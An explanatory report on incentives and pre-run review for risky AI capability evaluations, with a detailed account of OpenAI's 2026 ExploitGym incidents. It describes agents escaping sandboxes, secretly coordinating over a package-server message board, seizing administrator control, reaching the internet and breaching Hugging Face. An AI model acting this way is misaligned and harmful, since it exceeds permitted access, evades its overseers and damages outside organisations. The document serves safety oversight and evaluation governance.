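# Staff incentives and pre-run review for risky AI evaluations

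## Why laboratories run risky evaluations, and who is involved

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do at its strongest. AI companies run these tests on new models before release, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government oversees, runs them on models from several companies. Many of the tests concern harmful abilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists cyberattack, knowledge about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, psychological manipulation and AI research itself. To see a model's full ability, evaluators often switch off its safeguards: the classifiers that block dangerous requests, the monitors that watch for misuse and the instructions that limit a released model. They run the model in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to keep it from affecting other systems.

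Preventing harm then depends on the sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI's sandbox failed, and models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for machine-learning models and data sets. That summer, Anthropic, Meta and AISI also disclosed tests in which models acted against real organisations or people.

Cyber evaluations are often capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that evaluators invent a scenario for the model and hide a secret, called the flag, on a different computer in the same network. The model has to break into that computer and bring back the flag, and the evaluators don't tell it how.

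*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a large and difficult set of such exercises. Its 898 tasks come from real flaws in widely used programs, the JavaScript engine of Chromium-based browsers, and the Linux kernel. Each task gives an agent (a model connected to tools that acts over many steps) an input that triggers a known flaw. The agent has to turn that input into a working attack that runs code with unauthorized privileges, which are needed to read the flag.

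### Why the safeguards come off

GPT-5.5 solved 120 ExploitGym tasks with OpenAI's safety filters off and none with the default filters on. The filters stopped 88.2% of attempts before the model used any tools, and the remaining attempts never got past reconnaissance. A laboratory that tested only the filtered version would therefore report a score of zero, but anyone who got around the filters would have a model that can solve 120 tasks. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues more generally that adversaries can bypass safeguards, so testing without them estimates the harm that someone with unrestricted access could do.

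Evaluators remove safeguards to different degrees. Wang and colleagues switched off only the content filters, and GPT-5.4 still declined 36 tasks because of its training. The Anthropic models in the 2026 incidents had also kept their safety training, although the company sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions that lack it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* describes two common methods of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability. Evaluators can prompt a helpful-only model or fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. One developer quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also lists tool use, and says the purpose is to "avoid underestimating model capabilities".

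Underestimation matters because a failed task is weaker evidence than a successful one. Capturing a flag proves that the model can do it, but a failure proves very little until the evaluators have excluded explanations such as poor tools, a badly written prompt or too little time. Developers nonetheless rely on failures. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post from the AI Lab Watch blog, quotes a developer's description of one type of capture-the-flag task as an effective "rule-out" evaluation, because models without these skills are unlikely to help an expert attacker much. A low score therefore lets the company set the risk aside. The post questions whether the elicitation behind such scores is always good enough, and suggests that Anthropic's may be weaker than that of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, though it allows that there may be a fine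 reason. *The Singapore Consensus* goes further and states that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

### What the evaluation team and the security team each want

The evaluation team consists of the researchers who design a test and need its result. The security team is responsible for the sandbox, the network around it and the response to alerts. The two teams disagree on six design choices.

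| Design choice | What it adds to the measurement | What it adds to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Shows the model's ability instead of the filter's | Nothing blocks an attack that strays outside the test |
| Internet or software-package access | Gives the model tools that a human attacker would have | Opens a route to real systems, directly or through the package server |
| Realistic targets | Makes the score a better guide to performance outside the test | Leaves few signs that distinguish a real system from a mock one |
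| Long runs | Catches solutions that arrive late | Allows more time to find routes nobody intended |
| Many parallel runs | Separates ability from luck | Produces more activity to watch, and lets runs pool findings over shared services |
| Tasks that may be unsolvable | Leaves room above the best current score | Keeps the model searching where no permitted route exists |

The strongest and best-measured case for realism concerns the length of runs. Evaluators cap time, turns or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) to keep tests affordable and comparable. For years these caps made little difference, because models stopped improving early in a run. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the evaluation firm Irregular, found that this began to change with models from November 2025 onward, which can make good use of budgets 10 to 50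 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In AISI's illustration, a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could put it over a danger threshold.

AISI's later study, *More compute, more capability*, measures the same effect in hours of human work. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the leading models had an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. AISI estimates that one simulated network attack would take an expert 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. So if a security team shortens runs to limit exposure, the company's estimate of the task length its model can handle could be too low by a factor of seven. A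 single run with the 50-million-token limit cost AISI only about $10 on average, though the total rises with the number of tasks and repeats.

Long runs can also be less safe. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July breach primarily to agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning effort, and reports that some turned to riskier, out-of-bounds strategies as the effort grew. To economize on runs, AISI and Irregular propose measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It falls as budgets grow, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. This measure might also help the two teams settle on a safety limit, though the limit would probably sacrifice a few late solutions on the hard tasks that evaluators care about.

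AISI's *Incident Report* says the agents in its July tests had internet access because a capable human attacker has it and because they needed to download tools. The reasoning is plausible, since a test without manuals or tools measures a weaker attacker than defenders will meet and could miss an important ability. But AISI doesn't compare scores with and without access, so the size of the loss is unknown, unlike the loss from short runs. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the research organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Simon Willison, a software developer, was surprised that AISI used no network sandboxing, and thought attacks on real targets were a predictable result once the classifiers were off too.

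Some evaluations allow partial network access. *CyberBinGym* (2026) disables web search, gives the target machine no outside connection and lets the analysis machines reach the outside only through a proxy that restricts traffic. OpenAI ran an internal server that fetched software packages on the agents' behalf. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that its network controls "balanced security and utility" based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Agents then exploited flaws in that server to reach the internet, so partial access is only as safe as the software that provides it. AISI's sandboxing protocol distinguishes isolation of the tools a model may use, the host machine it runs on and the network it can reach. In AISI's July incident, the host isolation held, but the network was open by design.

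Realistic targets raise the question of scope, meaning which targets and actions a test permits. Anthropic points out that cyber exercises commonly contain lifelike details, so a model cannot tell from a convincing company website that it has left the exercise. Anthropic stated in its prompts that there was no internet access but set no limits on where to look for the flag, and it thinks a clear list of permitted systems would likely have kept Claude off the internet. Such a list would have almost no effect on the measurement. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks or military systems, and should not. Realism can also lower the estimate of danger. When Wang and colleagues turned on standard defences and repeated the successful tasks, Claude Mythos Preview's solutions fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's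 from 120 to 21.

No setting removes the deeper difficulty that the behavior that shows a model's capability can also cause an intrusion. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in ExploitGym, 90 of them through some flaw other than the one in the task. Wang and colleagues left these 90 out of the main score but regard them as an important sign of capability. They are right, because skilled attackers find other ways in. The security team fears the same behavior because it produces an intrusion if the other flaw lets the model out of the sandbox.

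Tasks without a known solution add to the risk that models will break the rules. The best models already score close to 100% on the longest of AISI's narrow cyber tasks, so evaluators need harder ones to measure the limits of what models can do. Some flaws in ExploitGym may not be exploitable, and nobody has a reference solution for every task, though this does keep answers out of the models' training data. Before the breach, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 were 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board during the incident. AISI also sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but some of its agents strayed from the intended route even when they had instructions for it. Removing broken tasks should therefore reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

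The two teams have more in common on parallel runs than the table suggests. Evaluators need repeats because one attempt may fail by chance. For example, AISI gave several models 10 or 15 runs on a simulated network at up to 10 million tokens, and five more at up to 100 million. At OpenAI, agents in supposedly separate runs shared discoveries and pooled computing power. That is a security failure, and it also spoils the measurement because the score no longer measures one agent working alone.

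The same is true of some of the safeguards. OpenAI later found that its production software and system prompt can reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, so a test without them gives up a lot of protection. A classifier that blocks attacks changes the result, but a monitor that only raises an alarm doesn't affect the score unless somebody stops the run. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." Hobbhahn, who defended AISI's design, agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

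### Who takes part

The evaluation team knows best what an ordinary run looks like. When AISI's security team noticed odd data transfers on 28 July 2026, the people running the evaluation reviewed the agent's activity and quickly found the cause. The people who run an evaluation may not have designed its tasks. For example, academics designed ExploitGym, while staff at the AI companies commented on the design, arranged access to models and helped run some of the experiments.

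Outside contractors supply whole evaluation environments. Anthropic uses firms such as Irregular because they provide an independent assessment and more varied scenarios than it could build alone. But knowledge of the set-up is then split between two companies. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left test machines connected to the internet, and neither company noticed.

An alert goes first to the on-call responder, the engineer on duty, who may never have seen the test design. The next step depends on who has stop authority, the recognised power of a named person or team to halt a run. At OpenAI in June 2026, on-call staff had to advise whether an ExploitGym run should stop. A safety committee is much less involved at this stage, because a run of a few hours leaves little time to convene one. Its work comes in the weeks after an incident, as when OpenAI (2026) placed its review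 of the breach under the oversight of its Safety and Security Committee.

An executive responsible for a model's release date may have no part in the test but still has to wait for its result. OpenAI and Anthropic both use these evaluations to design the safeguards that a model will ship with, so a late result can delay the release.

### Three separate approvals

"Approving a model" can refer to any of three decisions. Approving a test run means agreeing that a particular model may run in a particular sandbox, with stated access and limits. That decision depends on whether the containment would hold if the model turned out stronger than expected. Approving internal use lets employees use the model, for instance on the company's own code, and depends on which systems and data it can reach there. Approving release lets the company offer the model to customers, and depends on what outsiders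 could do with it and how well the safeguards would stop them.

A strict rule for releasing a model may not apply to testing it or using it internally. The model that drove the Hugging Face breach was an internal research prototype that, according to OpenAI (2026), the company never intended to release, so a release review would not have covered it. OpenAI already monitored models' written reasoning in a significant majority of its internal coding-agent use and in many of its largest training runs, but not in the evaluations involved in the breach. Those evaluations therefore had fewer safeguards than either released models, which had customer-facing safeguards, or most internal coding work, even though OpenAI was still trying to establish what the prototype could do. Only after the breach did OpenAI restrict internal use of the prototype by deactivating and encrypting it and barring research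 access.

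## How incentives affect the decision to run, stop or refuse

An evaluation team can show its manager a score when a test ends. Good security work is harder to show because its result is that no breach happens, and a neglected sandbox looks just as good until a model escapes. Companies therefore see much more of the evaluation work than of the security work, which affects how staff spend their time and how willing they are to stop a run.

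### Paying for measurable work

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employee who has several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. With two tasks, the employee's pay is

w = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂

At a laboratory, x₁ could measure output such as test results or releases, and x₂ could measure containment work. The fixed salary is α, and β₁ and β₂ are the extra pay for each unit of x₁ and x₂. The employee chooses how much effort to put into each task. Each measure equals the effort put into its task plus random error, so pay tied to a noisy measure depends partly on luck.

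The employee keeps adding effort to a task until the fatigue and lost free time from another hour would outweigh the extra pay. In the simplest version, this burden depends only on total hours, not on how they are split between testing and containment work such as checking firewall rules. Any gap between β₁ and β₂ then moves all the effort to the better-paid task. Because containment work is hard to measure, a bonus for it would mostly reward luck, so the employer sets β₂ at or near zero. Even a small bonus for test results will then draw effort away from containment.

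In that case, an employer who needs both tasks should also set β₁ to zero and pay a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that this holds even for an employee who doesn't mind risk, if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task. In their model, employees on a fixed salary still work because they enjoy working up to a point. Up to that point they don't care which task they do, so they follow the employer's instructions.

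Tasks often compete only in part. For an employer who has no usable measure of containment, the best bonus on test results is then

β₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on testing and on containment. C₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes further effort on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure the same effect within each task. r is the employee's dislike of risk, and σ₁² is the error in measuring x₁. If the tasks compete for time, C₁₂ is positive, and the best bonus on test results shrinks as containment becomes more valuable and can fall below zero. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and a larger bonus is safe. For example, an engineer who automates sandbox set-up may also make tests quicker to run.

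An employer can also split the work, giving the measurable tasks to one employee with strong incentives and the rest to another with weaker ones. Laboratories do roughly this when they separate the evaluation team from the security team. The split protects the security engineers' time, but it gives the evaluation team even less reason to want to stop a run. It therefore probably helps only if the security team can refuse a run.

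Rules are another substitute for bonuses, and Holmstrom and Milgrom expect employers to use them most where performance is hard to assess. Pre-run review is one such rule. If no run can start until someone has tried to reach the internet from inside the sandbox, the company doesn't have to measure how careful its researchers were.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found a similar imbalance at technology companies. They interviewed 25 people, most of them in responsible-AI roles, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. Product teams worked towards company-wide metrics such as revenue or monthly users, and promotions depended on those metrics and on meeting launch dates. An ethical concern that might delay a launch worked against both the metrics and the launch date. The companies had between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand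 employees, so they did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, which were smaller in 2022. The interviews support the mechanism but can't show how large β₁ is at those two laboratories. Estimating it would require the laboratories' own bonus and promotion criteria.

A deadline can have the same effect as a bonus. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), executives answered two employees' warnings by citing the release date.

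### When a halt is worth its cost

Suppose that an alert arrives during a run and that a halt would cost the company D in delay. If the run continues, there is a probability p of a breach that costs L and that a halt would have prevented. Continuing therefore costs pL on average, and the company should halt when this is more than D, which means when

p > D/L

The person who makes the decision rarely bears these costs in the same proportions. Someone who bears a share a of the delay and a share b of the loss compares aD with pbL, and halts only when

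p > (a/b)(D/L)

The numbers in this example are invented. A halt costs $200,000 and a breach costs $50 million, so the company should halt when p exceeds 0.4%. An engineer who bears half the cost of a halt (a = 0.5) but only 1% of the loss from a breach (b = 0.01) halts only when p exceeds 20%. If the probability p is 5%, continuing costs the company $2.5 million on average, more than twelve times the cost of a halt. The engineer's own expected loss from continuing is $25,000, while a halt would cost her $100,000, so she lets the run continue.

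The $100,000 represents the personal downsides of a halt for her, such as a missed deadline or annoyed colleagues, not a deduction from her salary. Her share of the loss from a breach is small because the company pays for it and the blame is spread across many people. If that share, b, were 0.2%, her threshold would be 100%, and no warning could be strong enough to make her stop.

A breach can also harm people outside the company, as it did at Hugging Face. The table adds an invented figure of $200 million for this harm to the example.

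| Whose costs count | Cost of a halt | Loss from a breach | Halt when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | $200,000 | $250 million | 0.08% |
| The company, if it pays outsiders nothing | $200,000 | $50 million | 0.4% |
| The engineer | $100,000 | $500,000 | 20% |
| The engineer, if the company pays for all outside harm | $100,000 | $2.5 million | 4% |
| The engineer, if she bears only 1% of the delay | $2,000 | $500,000 | 0.4% |

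Making the company pay for outside harm lowers its threshold to the level that is best for everyone, but the engineer's remains fifty times higher. Her threshold matches the company's only when she bears the same share of the loss as of the delay. A company can't make her pay half of a $50 million loss, and punishing staff after breaches would give them a reason to hide early signs. It can much more easily reduce her share of the delay by promising that nobody will suffer for halting a run in good faith.

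A promise to protect staff who raise concerns has to be credible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one developer only 25% for its speak-up culture, because its policy on raising concerns doesn't guarantee anonymity or freedom from retaliation.

Shorter pauses also help because they lower D. If a brief pause to inspect the logs costs $5,000, the company's threshold falls to 0.01% and the engineer's to 0.5%. This only works if the run can resume where it left off and the logs can settle the question.

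The formula also needs an estimate of p, which staff may not have when an alert arrives. The on-call staff advising on an ExploitGym run at OpenAI on 27 June 2026 had to judge p while the run was under way. If the evidence can't show whether p is above or below the 0.4% threshold, the outcome depends on the default rule. Suppose the evidence shows only that p lies between 0.1% and 10%. The run continues if the rule is to continue unless someone shows that it is dangerous, but stops if the rule is to pause unless someone shows that it is harmless.

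A rule of "pause unless shown harmless" also puts the burden of proof on the evaluation team, which knows the test best and has to explain the anomaly before it can get its result. Under the opposite rule, a security engineer who knows less about the test has to make the case for pausing it. An intern at a large technology company described a similar burden to Ali and colleagues. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by not restraining its product than by restraining it. He never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company carried on as before.

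Reversing the burden of proof can be expensive. If one alert in 1,000 signals a real breach, full halts for all 1,000 would cost $200 million in the example and prevent one $50 million loss. Brief pauses at $5,000 each would cost $5 million in total. "Harmless" has to mean that p is below an agreed threshold, since no team can prove that a run carries no risk.

### Many runs with one set-up

A risk that is too small to justify stopping one run can be large over a whole evaluation. If each run has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a breach, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. One attempt at each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks would give 59%. Yet 0.1% is below the company's threshold of 0.4%, so an engineer who considered each run separately would never stop one, even if she cared only about the company's interests. Somebody therefore has to make the decision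 for the evaluation as a whole.

In practice the runs are not independent, because they share a network, a package server and usually most of a prompt. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the set-up has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that gives every run a 1% chance of a breach. The average risk per run is still 0.1%. The chance of at least one breach in 1,000 runs is only about 10%, because nine set-ups out of ten have no flaw. But a flawed set-up would produce about ten breaches if nobody noticed the first.

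A check before the start is worth far more when runs share a flaw. A perfect check for the shared flaw removes a 10% chance of losing $50 million, so it saves $5 million on average, even if the company would have stopped after the first breach. If every run had its own unrelated cause of failure, a perfect check of one run would save 0.1% of $50 million on average, or $50,000, which wouldn't justify a delay costing $200,000. The internet connection that Anthropic and Irregular both overlooked was a shared flaw.

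Real checks miss some flaws, but a check that finds the flaw only half the time would still save $2.5 million in the example. The result holds only for the set-up that the reviewers saw, so they should check again if the network or the prompt changes, or if the model is stronger, because a stronger model may be able to exploit a weakness that earlier models could not.

### How people get used to anomalies

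Staff who have seen many strange but harmless events tend to estimate p too low. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing all seven people on board. A rubber seal in one of the booster rockets had failed in the cold. Engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights, but those shuttles had returned safely, and each safe return made the next damaged seal easier to accept.

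Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people come to regard a departure from correct practice as normal because no disaster has followed from it. They can misread or ignore warning signs for years. Nobody has to break a rule knowingly, because the standard shifts a little each time.

The reasoning behind this is partly right, since runs without a breach are some evidence that a set-up is safe. In the example of the shared flaw, 100 such runs reduce the chance that the flaw exists from 10% to about 4%. But if the flaw causes a breach in only one run in 1,000, the chance falls only to about 9%. A good record is therefore the weakest evidence against flaws that rarely cause a breach, and a large evaluation may have enough runs to trigger even those.

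If a model makes an unexplained network request, the sandbox may not work as its designers thought, even if nothing harmful happens. A team that has seen fifty such requests may stop investigating them, although the fifty-first could come from a stronger model that can exploit the connection. Writing an explanation for each request would at least show which ones somebody understood and which ones people had merely got used to.

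The burden of proof had also shifted before the Challenger launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. Robert Lund, the company's head of engineering, later testified that they had found themselves trying to prove the booster would fail, but could not.

People in the American space industry call the rush to launch "go fever". Part of it is reluctance to waste the money and time already spent. The stopping formula should leave past spending out of D unless a halt would destroy results that the team would have to produce again. The other part is fear of looking less than fully committed to the team's goal. That fear belongs in the engineer's calculation because it raises her share of the loss from a halt.

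### What staff do with a concern

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when engineers object. It draws on 115 survey responses collected between May and August 2022 and interviews with 21 of the respondents. The questions covered any ethical concern respondents had had about software they worked on. The respondents were volunteers, so the study can't show how common any experience is, but it describes in detail why some objections succeeded and others failed.

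One engineer reported a problem in a program for checking the safety of construction cranes, and the company held a big investigation that traced it to a data-entry error. Several well-known crane accidents had already made everyone nervous. On another project, he objected that rounding map coordinates would deny some people insurance, and he proposed that the program flag borderline cases for a further check. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. His solution there was workable, so the different responses seem to reflect what the people above him stood to lose.

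Refusal sometimes worked. An engineer on hospital software told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he would not take part in a rushed update that might endanger patients. Management then reconsidered whether it needed the update. Other people could not take that risk. Respondents mentioned debts, dependants and fear of a bad reference, and one explained that Indian engineers on American work visas often have to find a new job quickly or leave the country. Savings, seniority and a choice of other projects made it easier to object. These circumstances change a in the stopping formula, so two engineers who agree about the danger may still make different decisions.

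Some respondents put in less effort, did the job badly on purpose or pretended to have finished it instead of arguing. This may be a tolerable way to resist building a spam tool, but in containment work it would be dangerous, because managers would believe that someone had checked the sandbox. A reviewer who disagrees with a run needs a way to refuse openly. Resignation had mixed results. One respondent's company hired a replacement, while another engineer's client cancelled the project.

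Friendly workplaces did not always make it easier to speak up. Some people did so because they trusted their managers, but others found it harder to confront a boss they liked. One interviewee said remote work had given him the distance he needed to raise concerns. A company therefore can't rely on good relations between the evaluation team and the security team to bring out concerns.

The people Ali and colleagues interviewed had the advantage that ethics was their job, but most had no authority to require changes. One left his company because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a launch, with no protection if he did. He thought people in such roles were often too junior to make that decision. Frequent reorganisations added to the difficulty. An intern had three bosses in three months, and each change could break the relationships staff relied on to get anything done.

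Interviewees had better experiences when they joined a project early, while its design could still change, than when a team consulted them just before launch. This lends some support to review before a run begins. The study may well have missed the most constrained staff, since many of the more than 150 people the researchers contacted declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements.

Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed 421 software developers in the San Francisco Bay Area in mid-2024. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Asked what they would do under pressure to build something that restricted people's freedoms, such as a security feature that could be used for surveillance, 74% said they would build it and 26% said they would refuse or escalate. The sample was not representative and the question was hypothetical.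 Since people like to present themselves as principled, the share who would actually refuse or escalate may be lower than 26%.

These studies concern products, and most of the people in them did not work on dangerous-capability tests. Asking to pause a test for an hour is a much smaller demand than asking a company to give up a product, and is more like the crane case than the surveillance question. Laboratory staff might therefore find it easier to object than these results suggest, at least when the test isn't holding up a release. Direct evidence would be better, but *Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) still describes AI developers' role in self-regulation as underexplored.

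### Incentives towards caution

Liability makes the company pay for some of the harm a breach does to outsiders, on top of its own loss. In the example, full liability lowers the company's threshold from 0.4% to 0.08% and the engineer's from 20% to 4%. The effect is weaker if claims are slow or uncertain, because a manager with a deadline this week will discount a lawsuit that may never come. Existing law may also not cover the careless decision itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that an action can be risky and violate a company's own safety policy without being illegal.

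A company whose model attacks an outside organisation may also damage its reputation and lose customers, and this possible loss belongs in L. The crane case suggests that fear of a public accident can make managers listen. One engineer interviewed by Widder and colleagues said that successes in ethics were really about marketing.

But these pressures depend on publicity. Most of the developers Miklian and Hoelscher surveyed felt that their companies dealt with social impact only after a problem became public. A company that fears for its reputation has a reason to prevent breaches, but also to keep quiet about a near miss that other laboratories could learn from.

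Staff who chose their job because they worry about AI may be cautious without a bonus for it. In the multitask model, people do some unmeasured work because they like it, though a strong bonus on other work can still draw them away from it. In the stopping formula, staff who worry about AI act as if b were larger. If an engineer cares about the company's loss as much as about the delay, a equals b and the engineer halts at 0.4%, as the company would. An engineer who also cares about outsiders halts earlier.

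Concern about safety can also be a reason to continue, since a researcher who believes the result will protect the public may think that delaying it makes people less safe. An organization that hires people who care about safety therefore still needs to decide in advance who can stop a run. And if the most worried employees resign, the next decision will be made by people who need stronger reasons to stop.

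Staff have more leverage as a group than individually, because a company can replace one engineer more easily than a whole team. In *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022) document 150 collective actions by technology workers and argue that such action can counter corporate pressure for growth and profit. But organising takes time, so it is better suited to changing the rules for future tests than to stopping a run already under way.

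Outside assessors working inside the company could help with individual decisions, because they lose little if a release is delayed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI, and a public commitment by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to adopt the practice. The pilots suggest that independent review of a company's internal AI use is feasible, but they were limited in scope and left out some safety-critical aspects of that use. An assessor would also need to see an alert during the run, and to have either the authority to stop it or quick access to someone who does.

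## OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluations, May to July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym got past the isolation around the test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. By then, OpenAI's staff had seen agents misuse the same infrastructure in late May, in late June and at the start of July.

Most of what is publicly known about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI's 26 August technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, covers the agents' conduct, but its agreed scope excluded OpenAI's response. News coverage such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* takes its account of the staff's decisions from OpenAI's report, so it doesn't independently confirm that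 account.

### The sighting in late May

The problems began in May, while OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward for completing tasks. One was the prototype that later drove the breach. Some tasks required files that the agents had no permitted way to get. On 12 May, one agent left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

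On 26 May, agents also used the server to reach the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed. The same day, more than six weeks before the breach, agents in an unrelated project used other people's accounts to write files to Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this episode to the breach.

Around that date, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some of the disallowed internet access. OpenAI doesn't name the team or say whom the team told, and its report doesn't mention a halt to the evaluations.

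Leaving the fault in place did harm beyond the risk of an immediate breach, because part of the prototype's training took place while agents could use the board. OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that contributed to the prototype and found that agents probed the systems around them more and more often as the run went on. Serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, also rose sharply. Some of the probing earned a reward, which makes a model more likely to do it again.

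The stopping formula, p > D/L, treats p, the chance of a breach, as given, but the failure to act in May probably raised p for the July tests. However, OpenAI measured these trends only after the breach, so the team in May may have seen a few odd events and no pattern.

### The alert of 27 June

On the evening of 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the package server. The next day, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using the server to exchange messages and get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop.

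The evidence of a misjudgement is clearer for this decision than for any other before the breach. The responders knew which test was responsible and that its agents were doing at least two things it did not permit. OpenAI doesn't say why the advice was given, who received it, or who had the authority to stop the test. Its plans after the breach include clarifying who decides whether to pause or end such activity, so this may have been unclear in June.

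The alert may have looked less serious because agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so scanning a network could pass for normal behavior. A security team that sees scanning usually wants to know whether an intruder has got in. Here the activity came from the company's own test, which might have seemed to explain the alert but did not show that the sandbox was containing the agents. The message board was evidence that it was not, since OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately.

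A short pause on 27 June to check the server's list of accounts would have given the responders a good chance of noticing two administrator accounts that the agents had created the evening before. A pause would also have been far less disruptive than abandoning the run. OpenAI doesn't say whether the responders checked. It reports finding the takeover on 5 July, and by then the agents had installed their own software on the server.

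OpenAI's wording, that stopping was "not required", fits a default of continuing a run unless someone shows it is dangerous. But OpenAI wrote that phrase two months later, and the on-call staff may have phrased the question differently.

### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents used the package server so heavily that it failed. Monitoring raised an alert on 5 July. While restoring the service, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control, and they opened a security incident. OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and some evaluations paused. The agents had held control for about nine days, and were interrupted because the server failed rather than because anyone had judged their conduct.

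According to the timeline in OpenAI's report, the security incident occurred at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and a rebuilt server was online at 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours later. Staff removed the login the agents had shared, blocked the route to administrator control and restricted the requests agents could make. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software.

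These were sensible fixes for a compromised server, but they did not address why agents with separate tasks were working together to compromise it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or see the significance of the agents' communication. The rebuild incidentally erased the board, the most visible sign of the problem, from the live system, although OpenAI had kept a copy of the old server's storage that someone could have searched.

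METR reports that OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July. Neither METR nor OpenAI names who approved it or describes a review beforehand. The new server had blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, so the fixes had some effect. But the earliest transcripts METR examined begin at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again by 00:06 on 8 July.

The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw, so a pre-run review that checked for known flaws would have missed it. But a reviewer could have recognised the general problem without finding the flaw, because agents had already used this server to reach the internet and then taken it over. The restart gave them a rebuilt version of it. OpenAI removed the server from the agents' environment only after the breach. Removing it on 7 July would have made it harder for agents to install software, which would probably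 have lowered some scores.

For the restart, OpenAI's researchers launched at least tens of thousands of agents in parallel, many of which ran for several days. The technical report mentions no smaller trial to see how agents behaved with the new server. A trial might have missed the problem too, but fewer agents would have been running if the fixes failed.

### The breach and the halt

Nobody at OpenAI knew about the breach, so the company never decided to tolerate it. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the evaluation. More batches of agents started on 10 and 11 July, and some joined the message board. By 13 July, agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

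A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. METR could not find out why, but thinks an outside process probably ended them. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data were affected.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, while OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluations were still running, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity on the package server. Responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own storage and took control of a machine on which the server ran. Stopping the runs sooner would have prevented at least part of this.

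The responders began the halt before they knew of any link to Hugging Face. They found the link on 20 July, when credentials the agents had collected matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from starting at all.

OpenAI's staff had more trouble shutting down the model than stopping the test. They reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with the prototype's family of models, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version. The authority to shut models down is of limited use if the person who has it can't find everything that is running.

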